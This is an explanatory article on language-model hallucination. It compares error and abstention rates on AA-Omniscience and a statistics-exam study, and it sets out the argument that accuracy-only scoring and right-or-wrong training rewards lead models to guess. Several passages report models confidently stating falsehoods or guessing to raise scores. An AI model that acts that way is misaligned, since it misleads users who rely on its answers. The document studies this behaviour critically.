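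Haya Coll's trial looked at how often o1-preview succeeded, while the paper's examples show what it did when it failed. The two are compatible, because a model can solve many more problems than GPT-4 and still never say that it can't solve one.

Neither exercise gives a rate, however. The document describes its examples as anecdotal, and a collection of failures cannot show how often a model declined other tasks. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet confidently gives wrong answers to an addition problem, a geography question and a science question in the document, but on SimpleQA it declined about half of the questions that it did not answer correctly.

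## What do tests of 2025 and 2026 models show?

Wrong answers have become less common in most leading models since late 2025, at least on hard factual questions that the models must answer from memory. But some OpenAI and Anthropic models gave more wrong answers than earlier models from the same company, and GPT-5.4 gave more than twice as many as GPT-5 on a set of statistics questions.

Most of the evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, which records errors as well as correct answers for models from more than a dozen companies. Artificial Analysis used the first version from November 2025 until autumn 2026, so results from that period are broadly comparable.

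### How AA-Omniscience tests a model

The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer. One question asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

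A program built on GPT-5 wrote these questions, whereas people wrote the ones in SimpleQA. The program drew facts from official documentation and other authoritative sources, turned them into questions, and checked that each question was clear and made sense without the source. "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" failed the check because only someone looking at the original page could know which example it meant. The program rewrote it to ask which type of JavaScript error using the delete operator on super.prop causes. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, which tests knowledge of a web page more than of Python.

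Jackson and colleagues also tested each question on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. So, as with SimpleQA, the error rates don't measure how often a model gets ordinary questions wrong.

The models have no web search or other tools. A chatbot with search could look up many of the answers, but Jackson and colleagues argue that memory still matters because a model needs it to choose what to search for. Their example is the abbreviation MCP, which in a software question usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that interprets it as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

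The models are told to admit when they don't know instead of guessing, but also to give only the answer, which leaves them little room to hedge. Error rates could well be higher without the instruction not to guess.

The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries such as the United States and Britain. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may give models from the same family an advantage.

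### Three metrics and a partial grade

Each model receives an accuracy, a hallucination rate and a net score, which the original paper calls the Omniscience Index. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores 0.

Partly correct answers neither earn nor lose points, but they stay in the denominator of all three metrics. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, 5 partly correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 25. The table compares the benchmark's rule with two alternatives.

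| Treatment of the 5 partly correct answers | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither right nor wrong (the benchmark's rule) | 40% | 30/60 = 50% | 10 |
| Wrong | 40% | 35/60 = 58% | 5 |
| Correct | 45% | 30/55 = 55% | 15 |

The benchmark's rule produces the lowest hallucination rate of the three. Treating the five answers as correct would raise the model's accuracy and net score but also its hallucination rate, because that rate's denominator would shrink.

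The grader is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model whose grades matched human grades more closely than those of three other candidates. Its instructions are somewhat inconsistent. In one example, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but in another, "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28. A third example accepts a height of 1.75 metres for 1.73, although the rules require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure. These inconsistencies affect all models, so they matter more for exact scores than for large differences between models.

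Each model normally answers the questions only once. Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, and the net scores barely changed. This rules out large random variation in the models' answers, but not luck in the choice of questions. A different set of 6,000 questions from the same sources could plausibly shift a net score by about two points in either direction.

### Three models above zero

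At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as correct ones, despite the instruction to abstain when they did not know.

GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 answered 49% of all questions wrong, which gave it a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. Its accuracy was 36%, but it answered only about 31% of all questions wrong.

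A model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues name this as a limitation of the net score, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

In the launch results, among models whose size is public, accuracy rose clearly with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently rise or fall. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger models in the Kimi K2 family, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also outscored some much larger models. The shift from non-answers to wrong answers that Zhou and colleagues found in models up to 2023 was therefore not an inevitable result of scale.

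### What a 1% hallucination rate leaves out

By September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the first version of the test, at 1% according to Jackson and colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the same leaderboard, but its hallucination rate was about 73%.

The small model achieved this by rarely giving a wrong answer when it had no correct one, which a model can do while knowing very little. The leaderboard's highlights don't include its accuracy, but Jackson and colleagues earlier measured 7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 4% for Gemma 3 1B, two models of similar size. If MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy were about 5%, then out of every hundred questions it would have answered about five correctly and one wrongly, and given no fully correct answer to the other 94, which would make it a safe but nearly useless source of facts.

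A high hallucination rate is also easy to misread. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a 91% rate for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and says the model almost always bluffs when it does not know something. That describes the metric fairly, but the metric covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. The model answered 54% of all the questions correctly, so it was wrong on only about 42% of the total.

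Some extreme values are probably data errors. In March 2026, the leaderboard's highlights listed hallucination rates of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus, although Jackson and colleagues had reported a rate of 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus at launch. Neither model appeared in the accuracy data, so the zeros probably stand for missing results.

### Version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the new version, half the original number. The company had removed "saturated" questions. The term generally refers to questions that so many models answer correctly that they no longer help distinguish one model from another.

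Removing easy questions can lower a model's score even if its answers don't change. Suppose a model gets 60% of the old questions right and 20% wrong, for a net score of 40. If it got 85% right and 5% wrong on the half that Artificial Analysis removed, then it got 35% right and 35% wrong on the remaining half, for a net score of 0. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on version 1.1 for this reason. Claude Fable 5.1 is an exception, with a net score of 46 on the new version and 43 on the old one, so old scores can't be converted to new ones by subtracting a fixed amount.

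Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on version 1.1, but two Google models are much less likely to give a wrong answer. The table shows the published figures and the error rates calculated from them. Artificial Analysis' highlights do not include Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy, but its net score was outside the top three and so no higher than 46. That limit and its hallucination rate of 4% imply that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

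| Version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | about 59% | below 50% |
| Error rate | 22% | about 5% | about 4% or less |
| Abstentions and partly correct answers | 10% | about 37% | at least 46% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% | 4% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 | 46 at most |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more correct answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon was wrong on about 7% of the questions it attempted, compared with about 24% for Fable 5.1, so it is the better choice for someone who would act on the answers without checking them. A user who could easily check every answer might still prefer Fable 5.1.

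Claude Opus 5.5 came second with a net score of 48, two points ahead of Fable 5.1. Because the test now has half as many questions, that lead is too small to show which of the two is better. But the difference in error rate between Fable 5.1 and Carbon is far too large to be due to chance.

Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions, so developers could raise a model's score by training it on those questions, without improving the model in general. The results show no sign of this on a large scale. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average.

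Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. These weights can rank two models in the opposite order from the net score. A model with 54% accuracy that never declined to answer would have a net score of 8 and get 5.4 index points from the two measures. A model with 5% accuracy and a 1% hallucination rate would have a net score of about 4 but get 5.45 points.

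### Fifteen models on statistics exams

AA-Omniscience tests recall, and errors in reasoning may follow a different trend. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, at high-school, introductory college and doctoral level. They counted wrong answers separately from responses that reached no conclusion and from blank responses, which came from technical faults or content filters.

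The table converts their percentages into numbers of questions and leaves out five intermediate or smaller models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No conclusion | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 47 | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude 4.6 | 50 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 40 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49 | 19 | 5 | 0 |
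| Gemini 3.1 | 56 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Grok 2-vision | 46 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 gave five more correct answers than GPT-5 and eleven more wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 67% to 74% between the two models, and the error rate rose from 10% to 25%. The Claude models changed in the same direction but by less, with three more correct answers and four more wrong ones. The latest Gemini and Grok models gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than their predecessors in the table.

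With only 73 questions, each answer is worth 1.4 percentage points. The increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is larger than chance would usually produce, but the changes in the other families could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 also looks like the exception among OpenAI's models, since the older GPT-4o gave 15 wrong answers, only three fewer than GPT-5.4.

Gemini 2.0 left 15 questions blank and Gemini 2.5 left none, so some of the rise in wrong answers between them probably comes from those 15 questions. Unusable output from raw models similarly exaggerated the trend in the Nature study.

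### Questions with missing information

Models lacked the information they needed to answer some of the statistics questions. McGee and colleagues sent each question separately, so the models never saw the earlier questions whose results were needed for seven items on the high-school exam. Other questions relied on images that some models could not interpret. Reaching no conclusion is the right response when necessary information is missing, but the researchers scored it as incorrect when they calculated accuracy.

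GPT-5.4 reached a conclusion in all but one case and Grok 4.3 in every case, so both must have chosen answers to questions that lacked essential data. Some of those answers may have been correct, since a guess among a few options often is. Grok 4.3 may therefore be poor at recognizing when a question cannot be answered, even though it led in accuracy.

AbstentionBench directly tested models' ability to abstain from answering. A small Llama model abstained less often after a stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can verify. Developers use similar training to teach models to reason at length, which suggests that newer models could get worse at abstaining. But GPT-5, which also reasons before it answers, ended without a conclusion more often than any other model in the statistics test, so reasoning training does not always stop models from declining to answer.

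Reasoning for longer can greatly improve a model's accuracy, even on questions of recall. Jackson and colleagues measured 28% accuracy for GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, 37% at low, 39% at medium and 41% at high. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy was 22% with reasoning on or off. Accuracy alone cannot show whether GPT-5 recalled more facts when it reasoned longer or just attempted more questions.

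### Four companies on the first version of AA-Omniscience

The next table shows results for leading models from four companies over ten months, all tested on version 1. Where a model has no published error rate, the table gives its accuracy minus its net score. Where the leaderboard's highlights omit a model's accuracy, the table gives an upper limit, because a model outside the top three can't be more accurate than the one in third place.

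| Model and date of result | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nov 2025 | 39% | 54% | 88% | −15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Nov 2025 | 53% | 40% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Mar 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Grok 4, Nov 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Grok 4.20 v2, Apr 2026 | 32% at most | 17% at most | 17% | 20 at most |
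| Claude 4.1 Opus, Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Mar 2026 | 46% | 32% | 60% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Apr 2026 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Sep 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| GPT-5 (high), Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 | 65% at most | 21% at most | not listed | 44 |

Small differences between scores from different dates mean little. The accuracy of Grok 4 and GPT-5 rose by about two points between their first published results and the March 2026 leaderboard, and that of Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose by about three, although the models kept the same names. Artificial Analysis may have corrected questions or changed the grading, or the companies may have updated the models.

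### Google and xAI

Google's models gave fewer wrong answers with each release, for two different reasons. According to The Decoder, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the same 88% hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was no more likely to decline a question it couldn't answer correctly. Its error rate was 40%, down from 54%, because it answered more questions correctly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reversed this. On the March leaderboard, its accuracy was slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro Preview's, 55% against 56%. But its hallucination rate was 50%, its error rate was a little over half its predecessor's, and its net score was twice as high. The results for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon on version 1.1 suggest that Google has since gone much further in the same direction, although they can't be compared exactly because the questions changed.

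xAI's Grok models show a similar exchange of accuracy for fewer errors. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed an updated Grok 4.20 with the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 17%. It therefore gave wrong answers to at most 17% of all questions, while Grok 4 had been wrong on about 39%. Its net score was outside the top three, though, which with so low a hallucination rate means that its accuracy was at most about 32%. Grok 4 had shared the highest accuracy of any model at launch.

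### Anthropic

Between November 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic's leading models gained about ten points of accuracy on AA-Omniscience while their error rate stayed between 31% and 33%. Judging by the totals, the additional correct answers came almost entirely from questions that the models would previously have declined or answered only in part.

Opus 4.7 then cut the error rate to about 20% with no gain in accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1, from a different line of models, was 21 points more accurate than Opus 4.7 but answered about 24% of questions wrong. It gave about five more correct answers for each additional wrong one, so the two models may well suit different uses.

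This is a milder form of the original problem. Fable 5.1 had both higher accuracy and a higher error rate than Opus 4.7 because the share of questions it declined or answered only in part was about 25 percentage points smaller. But excluding partly correct answers, about 26% of its attempted answers were wrong, compared with 30% for Opus 4.7.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's results vary most from one model to the next. Of the pairs compared earlier, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1 on PersonQA, but GPT-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many as o4-mini on SimpleQA. Whether OpenAI's newer models made more errors in 2025 therefore depends on which pair is compared.

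Error rates on AA-Omniscience also fell and then rose between versions. GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions wrongly. GPT-5.1 had an accuracy of about 38% and a net score just above zero, so its error rate must have been below 38%. GPT-5.2 gave at least about as many wrong answers as correct ones. Jackson and colleagues measured its accuracy at 44%, so its error rate was about 43% or more.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports a record accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5. The hallucination rate means that the model gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly, or 37% of all questions. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives 20, which matches the model's net score on the April leaderboard.

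GPT-5.5 thus had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but a lower error rate, because it rarely declined to answer but answered many more questions correctly. At that time, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were wrong on 20% and 22% of the questions, so much of GPT-5.5's remaining disadvantage came from how rarely it abstained. Artificial Analysis also attributes most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain in net score over GPT-5.4 to knowledge, and reports only a modest improvement in the hallucination rate.

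The difference between the questions helps to explain why wrong answers became rarer on AA-Omniscience but more common in the statistics test. Both tests suggest that the later GPT-5 models seldom declined to answer. On factual questions, they knew more, so they gave fewer wrong answers even though they seldom declined. On exam questions that lacked a graph or an earlier result, knowing more could not replace the missing information, so an answer was likely to be wrong.

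GPT-6 Astra reached a net score of 44 on version 1 in September 2026, the highest of any model. Its accuracy was at most 65%, so it answered at most about 21% of the questions wrong. That is less than half of GPT-5's error rate ten months earlier and well below GPT-5.5's.

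## Why does scoring by accuracy reward guessing?

A test scored by accuracy gives no credit for "I don't know", so an unsure model can gain points by guessing and can't lose any. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models still confidently state falsehoods after years of work on the problem. They first made the argument in a September 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that learning from text leaves a model unsure of many facts, and that developers then judge it by tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model about the penalty.

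Much of this is mathematics. In a talk on the OpenAI preprint, co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". A proof cannot establish whether accuracy scores have made models guess more in practice.

### Why abstaining never has the best expected score

Suppose a test scores every response either 1 or 0, always scores an abstention 0, and scores at least one possible response 1. Kalai and colleagues show in their Observation 1 that abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever probability the model assigns to each possible answer being correct.

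1. A response scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, so its expected score is the probability that it is correct.
2. An abstention always scores 0, so its expected score is 0.
3. At least one response on a finite list is correct, so the probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1 and cannot all be zero.
4. Some response therefore has an expected score above 0, which beats every abstention.

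A model that guesses someone's birthday without any information about it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, it would get about three right and 997 wrong, and an accuracy score would still rank it above a model that answered "I don't know" every time. In the preprint, OpenAI describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

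A guess gains more on average on a multiple-choice test than on an open question, where it is more likely to be wrong. If a model is unsure about 20 of 100 questions and picks blindly among four options for each, it gains five points on average, as much as it would from learning five new answers. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess on SimpleQA, which has open questions, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%. About one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

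Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still raise the score whenever a search fails to settle the question. If a question has no correct answer, a guess and an abstention both score 0.

The preprint rightly calls the proof trivial. The proof identifies the strategy for getting the highest score, but it doesn't show that any model follows that strategy. A model would do so only if something in its development led it to.

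### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards to see how common this kind of scoring was. Two of them, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, combine several existing benchmarks. The other two use one benchmark each, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Only one of the ten benchmarks across these leaderboards gives any credit for "I don't know".

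| Benchmark | Task | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
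| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | The fix must pass tests | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions about form | A program checks each instruction | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | A language model gives 1 to 10 points | Partial |

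Even WildBench may favour a flawed answer over an honest abstention. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a poor response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some problems, which can include factual errors and hallucinations. If a user asks for the history of a small town, "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a readable account with two invented dates. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the wording of the instructions and don't report how graders score abstentions in practice.

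Language models also grade the two mathematics benchmarks and Humanity's Last Exam, and such graders sometimes accept a long but incorrect solution. A wrong guess on these tests can therefore earn a point, which adds to the incentive to guess.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and some of them reward declining to answer. One, a test for social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

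After the review, updates to the Open LLM Leaderboard ended in 2025, and the general index from Artificial Analysis began to give a little weight to abstaining.

### Why models have something to guess about

A model can learn falsehoods from errors in the text used for pretraining, its first stage of training. But Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make mistakes even if every training statement were true. They show this by comparing the task of producing true statements with that of judging whether a given statement is valid.

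Any language model can do the second task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let |*V*| be the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of plausible false ones. The model judges a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The test consists half of valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half of false statements picked at random. The theorem is:

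generative error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging validity) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The generative error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, *δ*, measures a weak form of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If both terms are negligible, a model that misjudges 10% of statements must produce false output at least 20% of the time.

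The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The model classifies a false statement as valid only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the statement is at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

The model can also wrongly classify valid statements as false. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model also puts 20% of its output below the cutoff. Valid statements can make up only a small part of that output, because there are few of them and each one below the cutoff has a tiny probability, so nearly all of that output must be false.

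#### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that was missing from its training text. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's records are of species recorded only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. In the same way, they use the share of training facts that appear exactly once, called the singleton rate, to estimate how often the model will face a fact it has never seen.

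Suppose 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in a model's training data. The model will then have seen no answer for about 20% of the birthdays that come up. In a supplement, Kalai and colleagues prove that its judgements about those birthdays are on average no better than a coin flip, so it misjudges about 10% of statements overall. Doubling that gives a generative error rate of at least about 20%.

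The 20% bound is a close approximation only for very large training sets. The full theorem also subtracts 2/364 for birthdays (about half a percentage point), *δ*, and a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. This last term is about 12 points with a million examples and about half a point with a billion.

Country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles are also usually mentioned in several places, yet models have often invented references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but facts that appear only once can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue.

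Some errors aren't caused by missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process text in chunks that can span several letters, which makes individual letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out first and counted correctly.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a finished product must hallucinate. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, although it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Later training can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, which is why OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are unavoidable.

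#### A test with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between hallucination and one-off facts by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of all generated statements that are false. *PNAS* published the study, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, in February 2026.

The first experiments used very simple models that choose each item based on how often it followed the previous one in training. Each model learned from 10,000 statements, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, then generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated, so a false-statement rate below the share of facts seen only once is consistent with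 the theorem.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned versions of T5 and GPT-2, two older language models, on invented biographies. Again, the models made fewer false statements when the training data had fewer one-off facts. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. In GPT-2, the same late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them.

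The results support the general relationship but not the exact bound. Miao and Kearns didn't try to verify the bound's coefficients, because these varied with the model and the data in their trials. The test is also less independent than it looks. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which matches the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

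### Do leaderboards make models guess?

Pretraining explains why a model is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that it keeps guessing after further training because developers in effect optimise test scores throughout its development, when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. The paper offers no evidence for this from inside any company.

Kalai and Nachum work or have worked at OpenAI, as has Zhang, who is now at Isara Laboratories. Vempala, the fourth author, is at Georgia Tech and declares no competing interests. OpenAI employees are well placed to know how a laboratory chooses its models, but the company also has an interest in an explanation that puts much of the responsibility on tests the whole industry uses. That interest matters little for the proofs, which anyone can check, but it matters more for a claim about how companies behave.

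Scores could affect how models behave because developers try many changes and keep those that improve results. A change that makes a model abstain when unsure will usually lower its accuracy. For example, when Kalai and colleagues added a simple consistency check to four leading models, both errors and accuracy fell. A team that looked only at accuracy would reject such a change.

However, companies evidently look at more than accuracy. GPT-5-thinking-mini, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all had lower accuracy than their predecessors but gave far fewer wrong answers. Developers may still feel pressure to raise accuracy scores, but these releases show that they can resist it.

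Marketing may add to that pressure. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on all three. Kalai and colleagues note that SimpleQA accuracy is often used as a headline figure, which the benchmark's creators did not intend, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Tests designed to measure hallucination "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community", according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as quoted in the OpenAI preprint. None of this shows that marketing makes any model guess more.

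### What right-or-wrong rewards do to refusals

Accuracy scoring encourages guessing most directly in reinforcement learning, which changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the reward is the same as an accuracy score, and "I don't know" never earns anything on a question that has an answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with this reward on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The models were small by current standards, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues then tested them on three sets of unanswerable questions, two mathematical and one factual, with questions such as where all aliens are located.

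Refusals fell in every model on all three sets. On one set of mathematics problems, the refusal rate of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model dropped from 30% to 8%. After training, most refusal rates were close to zero, even though the prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

Shi and colleagues repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, on which only a refusal earned the point. Another model, o3-mini, wrote these versions using methods such as removing a necessary number or making a condition vague. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the standard training and the second is for the mixed training.

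| Model | Refusals on unanswerable word problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse, and the smallest did so only when unanswerable problems made up at least 30% of its training. Refusal also carried over to other subjects. After training only on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of the unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell slightly or not at all on most tests. The larger drops on AMC 2023 are imprecise because they are based on only 40 questions.

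This is good evidence that the rewards in training affect how often a model refuses. It doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the mixed training changed both the questions and what earned a point. Every problem in the standard training had an answer, so the models may have learned that problems always have answers, rather than that guessing when unsure can earn points. Either lesson would make refusals rarer. To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep the questions the same and change only the penalty for a wrong answer.

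The unanswerable problems were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's modifications and judged about 13% of them faulty.

Shi and colleagues report only accuracy for the answerable problems, so their experiment shows how training changed refusals on impossible questions, but not whether it changed the error rate on difficult, answerable ones.

In AbstentionBench, Llama 3.1 8B abstained less after reinforcement learning. This result supports the same conclusion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule either, and it also comes from a small model. Companies rarely publish the training rewards for leading commercial models in enough detail for outsiders to trace a change in abstention to those rewards.

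### Errors that incentives do not explain

Other researchers have proposed causes of hallucination that don't depend on test scoring. The OpenAI preprint lists several, including randomness in how a model picks words, early mistakes that lead to further ones, and false associations learned from training text. It also cites work in which fine-tuning a model on new information first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. Most of these could operate alongside a reward for guessing, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

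Right-or-wrong rewards can't easily explain why wrong answers rose even among the raw models that Zhou and colleagues tested, or why larger models did worse on TruthfulQA even when they couldn't abstain.

A reward for guessing can explain an error only if the model had some sign that it might be wrong. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for the same man look like guesses, and a model that avoided guessing could have withheld all three. But a model that has thoroughly learned a misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, with high confidence. Deducting a point for wrong answers would not prevent this error, because at that level of confidence the model would still expect a higher score from answering than from abstaining.

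## How large a penalty makes guessing unprofitable?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model gives an answer that has a probability *p* of being correct. It gains 1 point with probability *p* and loses *L* points with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if this expression is above zero. That happens when

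*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*. Kalai and colleagues use the four penalties in the table. The last column gives the expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct.

| Error penalty, *L* | Confidence threshold, *t* | Expected score at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy, under which a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Rearranging the formula gives the penalty for a chosen threshold, *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 100%. A 95% threshold requires a penalty of 19 points, and a 99% threshold requires 99.

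The average score over a whole test is *c* − *L* × *i*, which is above zero only if the share of attempted answers that are correct exceeds *t*. At *L* = 9, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero. Wei and colleagues note that none of the eight models they tested on SimpleQA did so. The best, o1-preview, got 47% of its attempts right.

### Giving points for abstaining

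A tester can create the same incentive by giving *t* points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering has a higher expected score when the chance of being right is above 75%.

Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts one version into the other. Here is the conversion for *t* = 0.75.

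| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| After subtracting 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| After dividing by 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

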